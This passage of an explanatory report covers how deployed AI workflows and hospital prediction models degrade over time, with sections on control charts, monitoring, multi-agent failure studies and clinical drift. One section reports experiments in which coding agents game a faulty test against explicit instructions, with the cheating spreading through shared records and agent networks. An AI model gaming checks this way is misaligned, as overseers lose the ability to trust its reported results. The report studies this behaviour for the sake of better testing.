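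n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that belong to 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.89, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

The insurer would need 74 days of claims for each version. With 300 claims per version, it would report a difference about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if the versions were equally good. A fall would have to be about eight points for a sample of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

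The team needs fewer claims if it runs both versions on the same ones, because only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If those make up 3% of the total, about 2,350 claims are enough. This is a good reason to keep a fixed test set, but 2,350 is still nearly eight times as many claims as the insurer uses.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the difference is squared in the formula. If the fall from 90% to 89% is spread evenly over ten releases, detecting the first drop of a tenth of a point takes about 1.4 million cases per version with separate samples. Comparing the tenth release with the original still takes 14,700 per version. A team that compares each version only with its predecessor is therefore using the comparison least likely to reveal the decline.

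### The moving baseline

Teams often allow a new version to score slightly worse than the old one, since it may be cheaper or faster. Suppose the insurer accepts a loss of up to one point against the version in use. A first version that scores 95% can give way to one at 94%, which becomes the baseline for one at 93%. After ten releases, the workflow may score 85% with every check passed. In general, if S₀ is the first score and m the permitted loss, the rule guarantees only that the score after k releases is at least

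S₀ − k × m

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, describes a sequence in which drug B passes against drug A and drug C then passes against drug B. Each may be slightly less effective than the one before, and no trial has compared C with A or a placebo. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data.

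In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same process for diagnostic algorithms that a manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next.

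When the approval rule compared each update with the last approved model, about nine updates were approved, and each had passed a statistical test. The final model had a sensitivity of 71.5% and a specificity of 71.9%, compared with 78.8% and 78.7% for the unchanged first model. Out of 1,000 ill patients, the final model would miss 285 instead of 212.

Comparing every update with the first model can fail as a remedy when models improve before they decline. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. A rule that compared each update with the first model accepted the later declines, because even a much worse update still beat the original.

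| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, small trade-offs | Final sensitivity, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all earlier approved models, with limits on accumulated error | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The strictest rule did well in both simulations. It also adjusts for the number of tests, since anyone who tests enough bad updates will eventually approve one by chance. However, it approves improvements more slowly. When the manufacturer proposed a large improvement every time, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strictest rule and 77.1% when each update was compared with the last approved model. Refusing all updates can mean missing much larger improvements. In a simulation where the models learned from growing amounts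 of data, the first model stayed at 57.4% sensitivity while the updated ones passed 95%.

Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to produce bio-creep, so it shows that the process can happen under plausible rules but doesn't measure how often manufacturers cause it. Most of their simulations assume that patients stay the same. When they let the relative quality of the models change over time, sensitivity ended at 63.3% even under the strict rule, compared with 77.3% for the untouched first model, because bad updates looked better at particular moments. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

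Real rules differ in which baseline they use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China treats an update to a medical device that comes only from new training data as minor unless performance differs significantly from the last registration. The manufacturer can handle minor updates without a new submission, so the registered version apparently remains the baseline, which prevents a gradual slide across small updates. But a small test set can easily show "no significant difference" even when performance has changed, as the insurer's 300 claims show.

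### Fixed limits and cumulative sums

Between releases, teams rely on alarms. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) is a review that cites measured declines in hospital models and proposes a typical set of alarm limits. The paper calls for a model to be checked if its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, drops by more than 5%. It also calls for a check if calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates, deviates by more than 20%. A model whose AUC drops by 4% and stays there will never cross the first limit. The paper also recommends retraining every six to twelve months, which limits how long such a loss can last if the retraining works.

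The standard tool in factories is the control chart. In its simplest form, the Shewhart chart, an alarm goes off when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, also uses the earlier readings, which is why JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* recommends it for small shifts and drifts. Let yᵢ be the distance of reading i from the normal mean, in standard deviations. For a quantity that should not rise, such as an error rate, the sum starts at C₀ = 0 and continues as

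Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The alarm goes off when Cᵢ exceeds h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from adding up and is usually set to half the shift the team wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart suits shifts of about one standard deviation.

Suppose the insurer's auditors independently decide 475 claims a week, and the workflow's normal error rate is 5%. The weekly figure then has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a fixed limit of three standard deviations lies at 8%. Now the true error rate starts to rise by 0.2 points a week. Leaving out random noise, y is 0.2 in the first week, 0.4 in the second and so on, and the cumulative sum runs

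0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.9, 6.4

It passes 5 in week 10, when the error rate is 7%. The fixed limit raises no alarm until week 16, at 8.2%.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average detection times for a sudden, lasting shift. The figures apply to independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average readings until alarm, fixed limit | Average readings until alarm, CUSUM |
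|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast and produces fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for a very large shift, so, according to the textbook, people often run both charts together. A related chart, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent readings more weight and detects small shifts about as quickly as the cumulative sum.

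Moving the fixed limit closer to the mean makes it more sensitive but also causes more false alarms. At two standard deviations instead of three, the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation drops from 44 readings to about 6, but false alarms come every 22 readings instead of every 370. According to the textbook, adding alarm rules, such as one for long runs of readings on one side of the mean, has the same effect. The cumulative sum improves this trade-off between speed and false alarms but does not remove it. An insurer that runs 20 cumulative sum charts on daily readings can expect a false alarm about every 23 days if the charts are independent.

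A team can make the sum temporarily more sensitive right after a change, when it most needs the sensitivity, by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation then falls from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. The insurer could do this after every model update.

All these charts need a fixed idea of what is normal. Many teams prefer to compare each week with the recent past, because winter brings more burst pipes and they don't want an alarm every December. Suppose the insurer compares each week's error rate with the average of the four weeks before it. If the rate rises by 0.2 points a week, that average is always 2.5 weeks old, so the difference settles at

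0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points

The difference stays at half a point while the error rate climbs to 15.4% after a year, so an alarm set at three points above the rolling average is very unlikely to go off. In the series without noise, even the cumulative sum remains at zero, because the allowance of 0.5 cancels the difference exactly. A longer window helps, since the same rise eventually produces a difference of 5.3 points against the average of the previous 52 weeks. But a longer window also reacts more to the seasonal changes the team wanted to ignore.

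### Monitoring without the right answers

Because of label delay, teams often monitor what they can observe immediately, above all the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the current share of cases in each category, a, with the earlier share, b:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose an investigation above 0.1 and retraining above 0.2. When the storm raised the share of handwritten invoices from 10% to 40%, the insurer's extraction accuracy dropped by 2.7 points. The index for that change is

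0.3 × ln 4 + (−0.3) × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.54

This is far above both limits, so input monitoring would have worked.

Monitoring the inputs fails when the right answers change and the inputs do not, as with the amended policy on seepage behind fitted kitchen units. Suppose such claims make up 6% of the total and the workflow has correctly refused them all. If nobody updates the document store after the amendment, the workflow keeps refusing them and its error rate rises from 5% to 11%. Customers still send the same kinds of photographs and invoices, so the index is zero. Monitoring the outputs does not help either, since the workflow refuses the same share of claims as before and the checking agent finds the same clause to support the refusals.

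The reason is general. If f(x) is the workflow's decision on claim x, its accuracy is

Σ P(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

Input monitoring measures only the first factor. When the second changes alone, every statistic that a team can compute from the claims and the workflow's decisions has the same distribution as before, so no threshold or chart can detect the change. The team needs either the right answers or outside knowledge, such as a note from the policy department. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe the medical equivalent, in which new treatment guidelines change how a patient's data relate to the outcome. Their alarms include the stability index, AUC and calibration, but the last two require known outcomes.

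Label delay adds to every detection time in the previous table. If the insurer learns the right answers after 90 days and takes one reading a day, it detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 100 days with a cumulative sum and 134 with a fixed limit. The cumulative sum is four times as fast but shortens the total wait by only a quarter, and the workflow decides 20,000 claims in the meantime. When the error rate rises slowly, the damage also grows during the wait. If the auditors in the earlier example had to wait 13 weeks for the right answers, the alarm from week 10 would reach them in week 23, when the error rate would have risen from 7% to 9.6%.

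The true answer to a prediction can take years to arrive, and sometimes it never does. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer judges it by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. The result is likely to influence what patients and doctors do next, so the true answer might not be measurable.

Independent audits avoid much of this delay but require skilled labour. If an experienced handler needs 20 minutes to decide a claim without seeing the draft, auditing 475 claims a week takes 158 hours, or about four full-time staff. One person could audit a quarter as many, but the standard deviation of the weekly figure would double to two percentage points. In the same series without noise, the cumulative sum would then raise its alarm in week 15, when the error rate is 8%, instead of week 10.

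## Controlled experiments on networks of AI agents

The theory explains how components that pass their own tests can fail together, but not how often they do. Experimenters can measure how often this happens by giving the same models the same tasks alone and in groups. They can also repeatedly feed a model its own output and watch for decline.

### A catalogue of failed runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected logs from seven open-source systems in which several agents share a task. In one of these, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a small software company. The researchers chose tasks that each system was designed for and counted a run as failed if it missed the task's objective. They report failure rates for six of the systems, ranging from 41% to 87%.

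The annotators started without a list of causes. They read more than 150 logs, named each problem they found and grouped similar ones. Three of them then labelled the same five logs independently. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement). After they rewrote, split and merged definitions over further rounds, kappa reached 0.88. That is high, but it comes from only 15 logs and from people who had worked out the definitions together.

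The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. Specification issues, such as disobeying the task's instructions or repeating a finished step, make up 42% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input, makes up 37%. The other 21% are verification problems, such as stopping too early or checking incorrectly. Another diagram in the same paper gives 37%, 31% and 31%, so the shares are approximate.

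The shares do not show how many failures came from interaction between agents, because a single agent can also repeat a step, and the category of misalignment between agents includes cases where an agent's actions contradict its own reasoning. The catalogue describes what went wrong in groups of agents but does not show whether one agent would have done better.

The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not fix the failures, because many of them come from how the group of agents is organised. Later catalogues are larger, but they don't settle this or show whether newer models fail less often on the same tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues' dataset has more than 1,600 annotated logs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts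 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only 81% of the detailed types, and the rarest types, such as sycophancy, took far more runs to find. A team that reads 50 of its own failed runs can therefore expect to see the main kinds of failure but miss some of the unusual ones.

Many of these failures would not trigger an alarm. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were silent and produced plausible but unusable answers. Automatic graders only partly solve this, because different judge models disagreed about the causes of failure even when given the correct answer.

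### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement, and gave single agents and groups the same instructions, tools and computing budget. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair.

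The claim that errors grow 17.2-fold without a coordinator and 4.4-fold with one comes from this study. The first figure is for "independent" agents, which work separately before a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The second is for "centralised" groups, in which a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In "decentralised" groups, agents debate with one another without a coordinator, while "hybrid" groups have both a coordinator and some direct exchange between agents.

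| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Reported error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the share of tasks solved. For independent agents it is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

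Kim and colleagues put the ratio of the group's failure rate to the single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Even a group that failed on every task would reach only 1.87, because the single agent already fails on 53% of tasks. The 17.2 is instead an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. The researchers derived it from the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, in the logs of each run.

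The confusion is understandable, since the paper also states that independent systems "propagate errors to 17.2× baseline". *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats both figures as ratios of failure probability, but it also proves that such a ratio cannot exceed the number of agents. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, too few for a ratio of 17.2. The measure is hard to interpret even when read correctly. Independent agents score highest on it, although they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. Once the analysis accounts for other properties of the group, the measure does not significantly predict performance (p = 0.66).

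The kind of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, centralised groups solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. On a planning game where each step depends on the one before, single agents solved 56.8%, centralised groups 28.2% and independent groups 17.0%. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, working in a group lowered performance by 0.3%. Interaction can therefore help or harm, and testers can't predict which from good results for each agent on its own. The fixed computing budget probably puts groups at a disadvantage, because their members have to split it. Two of the six task sets also had only 20 tasks per combination, so individual results there are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

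### Correct answers to the wrong question

A simpler experiment shows how a correct component can produce a wrong result. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on factual questions, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, the model searched the web itself. In another, it acted as an orchestrator that had to pass each question to a second copy of the same model, and only this copy could search. In a third, the orchestrator could either delegate or answer from memory.

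| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts newer than the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Delegation required | 77% | 66% |
| Delegation optional | 74% | 64% |
| No search | 53% | 1% |

A test on older facts alone would have found almost no loss of accuracy from delegation. On newer facts, accuracy fell by about ten points because the orchestrator often added wrong details to questions about things it didn't know. For example, when a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked the second agent about a Lord Huron song of the same name. The second agent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. A test that only compared the second agent's answers with the questions it received would have marked this answer as right.

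Delegation also hid problems from the agent that had to solve them. When a website refused access, a single agent could see the refusal and try elsewhere, and it still got 73% of the affected items right. When delegation was required, accuracy on these items was 54%, because the orchestrator saw only the second agent's final answer. Telling the second agent to report such failures helped only a little.

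GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate, but a smaller model, Qwen, did better with required delegation in six of eight comparisons. Some samples were small, with only 12 prompts about recent Nobel laureates. The questions were also simple enough for one agent to handle, so the experiment does not show how delegation works on tasks too large for one.

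Old information can mislead a second agent in a similar way. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), agents inherited outdated notes from another agent. The more capable models ignored these notes when they also received a current, well-supported one. Without the current note, every model followed the outdated one, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The models were small, but the result is relevant to the insurer's document store, where superseded wordings remain next to current ones. If the search returns both wordings in every test, the tests will not show what happens when it returns only the old one.

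### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up bad practice from each other. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of all 17 experiments in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

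When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison could exaggerate the effect, because problems on which one agent finds a cheat may be easier for all agents to cheat on. Later experiments avoided this by planting a record and changing one feature at a time. When the planted record showed a cheat labelled "accepted", 96% of agents cheated. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

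Someone who tested this model alone would have seen a 7% cheating rate and might reasonably have approved it. In the team, its weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same, but the material it could read changed. Testing a whole team would have helped, but the result would have depended on the record's contents. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced even this rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

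In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Per-component monitoring would have shown the reviewer working almost perfectly. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated too. The insurer's checking agent could have the same problem if the drafting agent can still find rejected drafts.

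Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents worked honestly. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

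When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so their percentages are weak evidence about other models. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The study shows that exposure can turn a rare fault into a common one, but it does not measure how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

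### Repeated editing

The experiments discussed so far cover what agents do to one another within a few steps, but two studies from 2026 follow a piece of work through a longer series of changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would restore the original, so the researchers could measure damage without asking experts to judge each edit. They ran ten such pairs in a row, each starting from the previous pair's output, for 19 models and documents from 52 fields.

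After these 20 edits, three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 fell from 91.5% after two edits to 48.3% after 20, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1% to 64.1%. If every pair of edits had preserved the same share as the first, GPT-5 would have ended at about 41% (0.915¹⁰) and Kimi K2.5 at about 39% (0.911¹⁰), which is too low for both and puts them in the wrong order.

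The average scores decline smoothly, like a gradual failure, but individual runs do not. Most pairs of edits left a document almost intact, while a few destroyed 10 to 30% of it or more. Drops of at least ten points account for about 80% of the total damage, so by the earlier definitions, most of the damage is sudden failure discovered late. Quality assurance could catch most of it by comparing the document before and after each edit. Checking only the first two edits would usually miss it, because only 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had such a drop by then, compared with 55% by the end.

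*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification Microsoft Research published in May 2026, describes the experiment as a stress test with a simplified setup and points out that deployed systems can add verification and human oversight. It reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models, but less than 1% for Python code. The experiment tests one model at a time, so it shows how errors accumulate in a shared document but not how agents influence each other.

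### Extending the same code

Programs that work can still become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent receives a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files, which must later handle JavaScript and C++, and finally three more languages. An agent that assumed Python files in every part of its program then has to rewrite much of it.

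The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent completed a whole problem without an error. "Structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complicated, rose in 77% of runs. Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects, whose code also worsened more slowly over time.

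The pass rate for core functions fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, though some of that may reflect harder requirements. Ordinary tests would have caught much of this decline, since the scoring includes regression tests, but they would have missed the erosion because a tangled program can still return the right output. The experiment covered only Python and had no human engineer to tidy the code between stages, as one might in a real project.

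### A simulation of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, across 847 simulated workflows, drifting groups of agents completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable groups. Rath modelled the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and generated the labels for right and wrong answers as part of the simulation. The lower completion rate therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions about agents, and the small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ.

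The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts workflows into drifting and stable ones using an index of 12 measures, including how often people have to intervene and how often agents agree, then reports that drifting workflows need three times as many human interventions and have almost six times as many conflicts between agents. Since interventions and conflicts worsen a workflow's index score, some of this difference follows from the sorting. The proposed remedies, which together reduce drift by 81.5%, come from the same simulation.

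Rath's hypothesis is still worth testing because small changes in how agents word requests, choose tools and hand over work could plausibly add up. The index also compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions, so the baseline doesn't move. Testing the hypothesis would require logs from real agents and an independent judgement of whether their work was right.

### From hours to months

The real experiments are good evidence that interaction between agents can cause failures that single-agent tests miss. Stojanovska and Vaid each kept the model the same and changed what it received from other agents, and accuracy or honesty fell sharply in some settings. Most of these failures appeared within a few steps. A team could find them before release if its system tests included recent facts, outdated notes and a record that already contained mistakes.

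There is much less evidence about slow decline. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, the coding problems had three to eight stages, and the longest series of document edits had 100. The insurer's workflow, at 200 claims a day, passes that number on its first day. None of these experiments included a provider that updates the model partway through, a claims handler who reads less each month, or correct answers that arrive after 90 days. Rath's simulation covers the equivalent of 3 to 18 months but used no real agents.

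## Long-term observation of deployed systems

Hospitals have the best long-term records of AI in use, because they store a model's predictions together with what later happened to the patients. Most of these records concern single prediction models, which are much simpler than AI workflows. But these models also depend on people and other software for their inputs, and staff act on their outputs, so some of the same failures can develop.

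### Four unchanged hospital systems

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, using the records of one large healthcare organisation. All four had met their targets in validation, a test on historical data before release. During the study, nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds, so any change in performance had to come from their surroundings.

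One of the study's two main measures is AUROC, also called AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if a model gives risks of 40% and 20% to two patients who then deteriorate, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three who stay well, there are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorated with one who stayed well. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, all except the 20% and 30% pair, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

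If the model had halved all five risks, the AUROC would still be 0.83, because the order would be the same. The other measure, the calibration slope, tests the risks themselves. A statistician converts each predicted risk p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and finds the values of a and b that best fit the actual outcomes:

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

Here b is the slope and a is the intercept. Perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. When the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme.

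System A predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71, and its calibration intercept from 0.02 to −0.18 to −0.36. If each slope and intercept come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 80% meant an actual risk of about 81% at validation, 74% in the first six months and 65% later. Ward staff review a list of patients whose scores exceed a fixed threshold, so these errors affect who gets on the list.

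| System and what it predicts | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods | Delay until the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
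| D: adverse outcome, from CT or MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines earlier and more consistently than ranking. Systems A and B fit this well, since their slopes fell clearly in the first six months while the change in AUROC was within the margin of error. System D fits it less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four, while its slope fell the least.

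A team that watches only one of the two measures can therefore miss a decline. Al-Horani and Tadesse's limits are 5% for AUC and 20% for calibration. If the slope is used to measure calibration, System A's later figures trigger only the calibration alarm, because its AUC is down by 4.9%. System D triggers only the AUC alarm, System B triggers both, and System C triggers neither, although its slope has fallen to 0.85.

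Most of this would have been visible despite label delay. System A's outcomes arrive within three days, so monthly calibration checks would have shown the decline as it happened. The delay matters more for System C, where confirming a diagnosis can take eight weeks.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also examined which other measures changed alongside the calibration slope. The study reports each association as a standardised coefficient, roughly the number of standard deviations the slope changes when the other measure rises by one standard deviation.

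| Change in surroundings | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

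Missing and late inputs tracked the decline more closely than changes in the patients did. The coefficients for demographics were too small to distinguish from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and form fields staff had not yet completed.

This resembles an emergent failure because a nurse who completes a form at the end of a shift may be following the ward's rules, and a laboratory that takes an hour longer may still meet its target, but the model gets less information than it had in validation. A hospital can count missing inputs at each prediction, without waiting for outcomes. The insurer could also count blank fields and late documents in its claim records.

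The evidence is limited to one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so nobody else can check whether the same products declined elsewhere. With at most 24 months of data per system, two quantities that both drift over time can correlate even if neither affects the other. The study excluded systems that engineers retrained or adjusted, and these may decline less. Some of the initial drop could also be a sudden effect of switching from historical to live data, but that can't explain the further fall after six months. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

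### When a system changes the outcomes used to judge it

Falling calibration can also mean that a system is working. If a warning leads doctors to give a treatment that prevents the predicted event, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". The paper's example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

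Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Another 10 deteriorate among the 900 patients without an alert. The model's alerts are right 40% of the time, and it catches 80% of the patients at risk (40 of 50). If staff treat everyone with an alert and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations, the alerts will appear in the records to be right only 20% of the time and to catch 67% of cases (20 of 30), though the model has not changed.

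Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how acting on a model's alerts affects its measured performance. They changed the records as if doctors had treated more of the patients with alerts and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective. A hospital that mistook this fall for a fault in the model might retrain or abandon a useful model.

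They propose a correction. The true share of correct alerts is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

where P(D | A) is the observed share of alerts followed by the event, P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, and CE is the change that the model causes in the overall event rate. In the example, the event rate falls from 5% to 3%, so CE is −0.02 and the formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the correct value. But the hospital observes only the 3%. To estimate the 5%, it has to know how well the treatment works, and it has to assume that its records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Nobody can test that assumption. The method also applies only to one prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas System A made about twelve predictions per patient.

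Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. The insurer can get such an answer from independent audits of claims, without risk to customers.

The same effect might explain part of Kopanitsa's results. Systems A and B lost the most calibration, and they are the ones that put patients on an escalation list or send alerts. Patients with a high score from System A also deteriorated less often than predicted, as they would if early treatment helped. However, the slope had little association with how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, though that is a poor measure of how many deteriorations they prevented. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but does not model it.

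Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies, so the prediction looks right. When engineers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts 0%. The figures are invented, but the example shows why a good score on live data is weak evidence when the model influences treatment, and how retraining can make the error worse.

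Retraining caused a related problem in a real laboratory. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a case reported by Day and colleagues in which an AI model influenced how staff classified results. Those classifications were then added to the model's retraining data and affected how well the updated version appeared to perform. The review suggests that laboratories may need separate, human-reviewed data to judge later versions objectively.

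### The Epic sepsis model

The evidence that Epic Systems' sepsis model deteriorated in use is weaker than the many citations of the model as an example suggest. Epic, a US supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives Epic's own range as 0.76 to 0.83.

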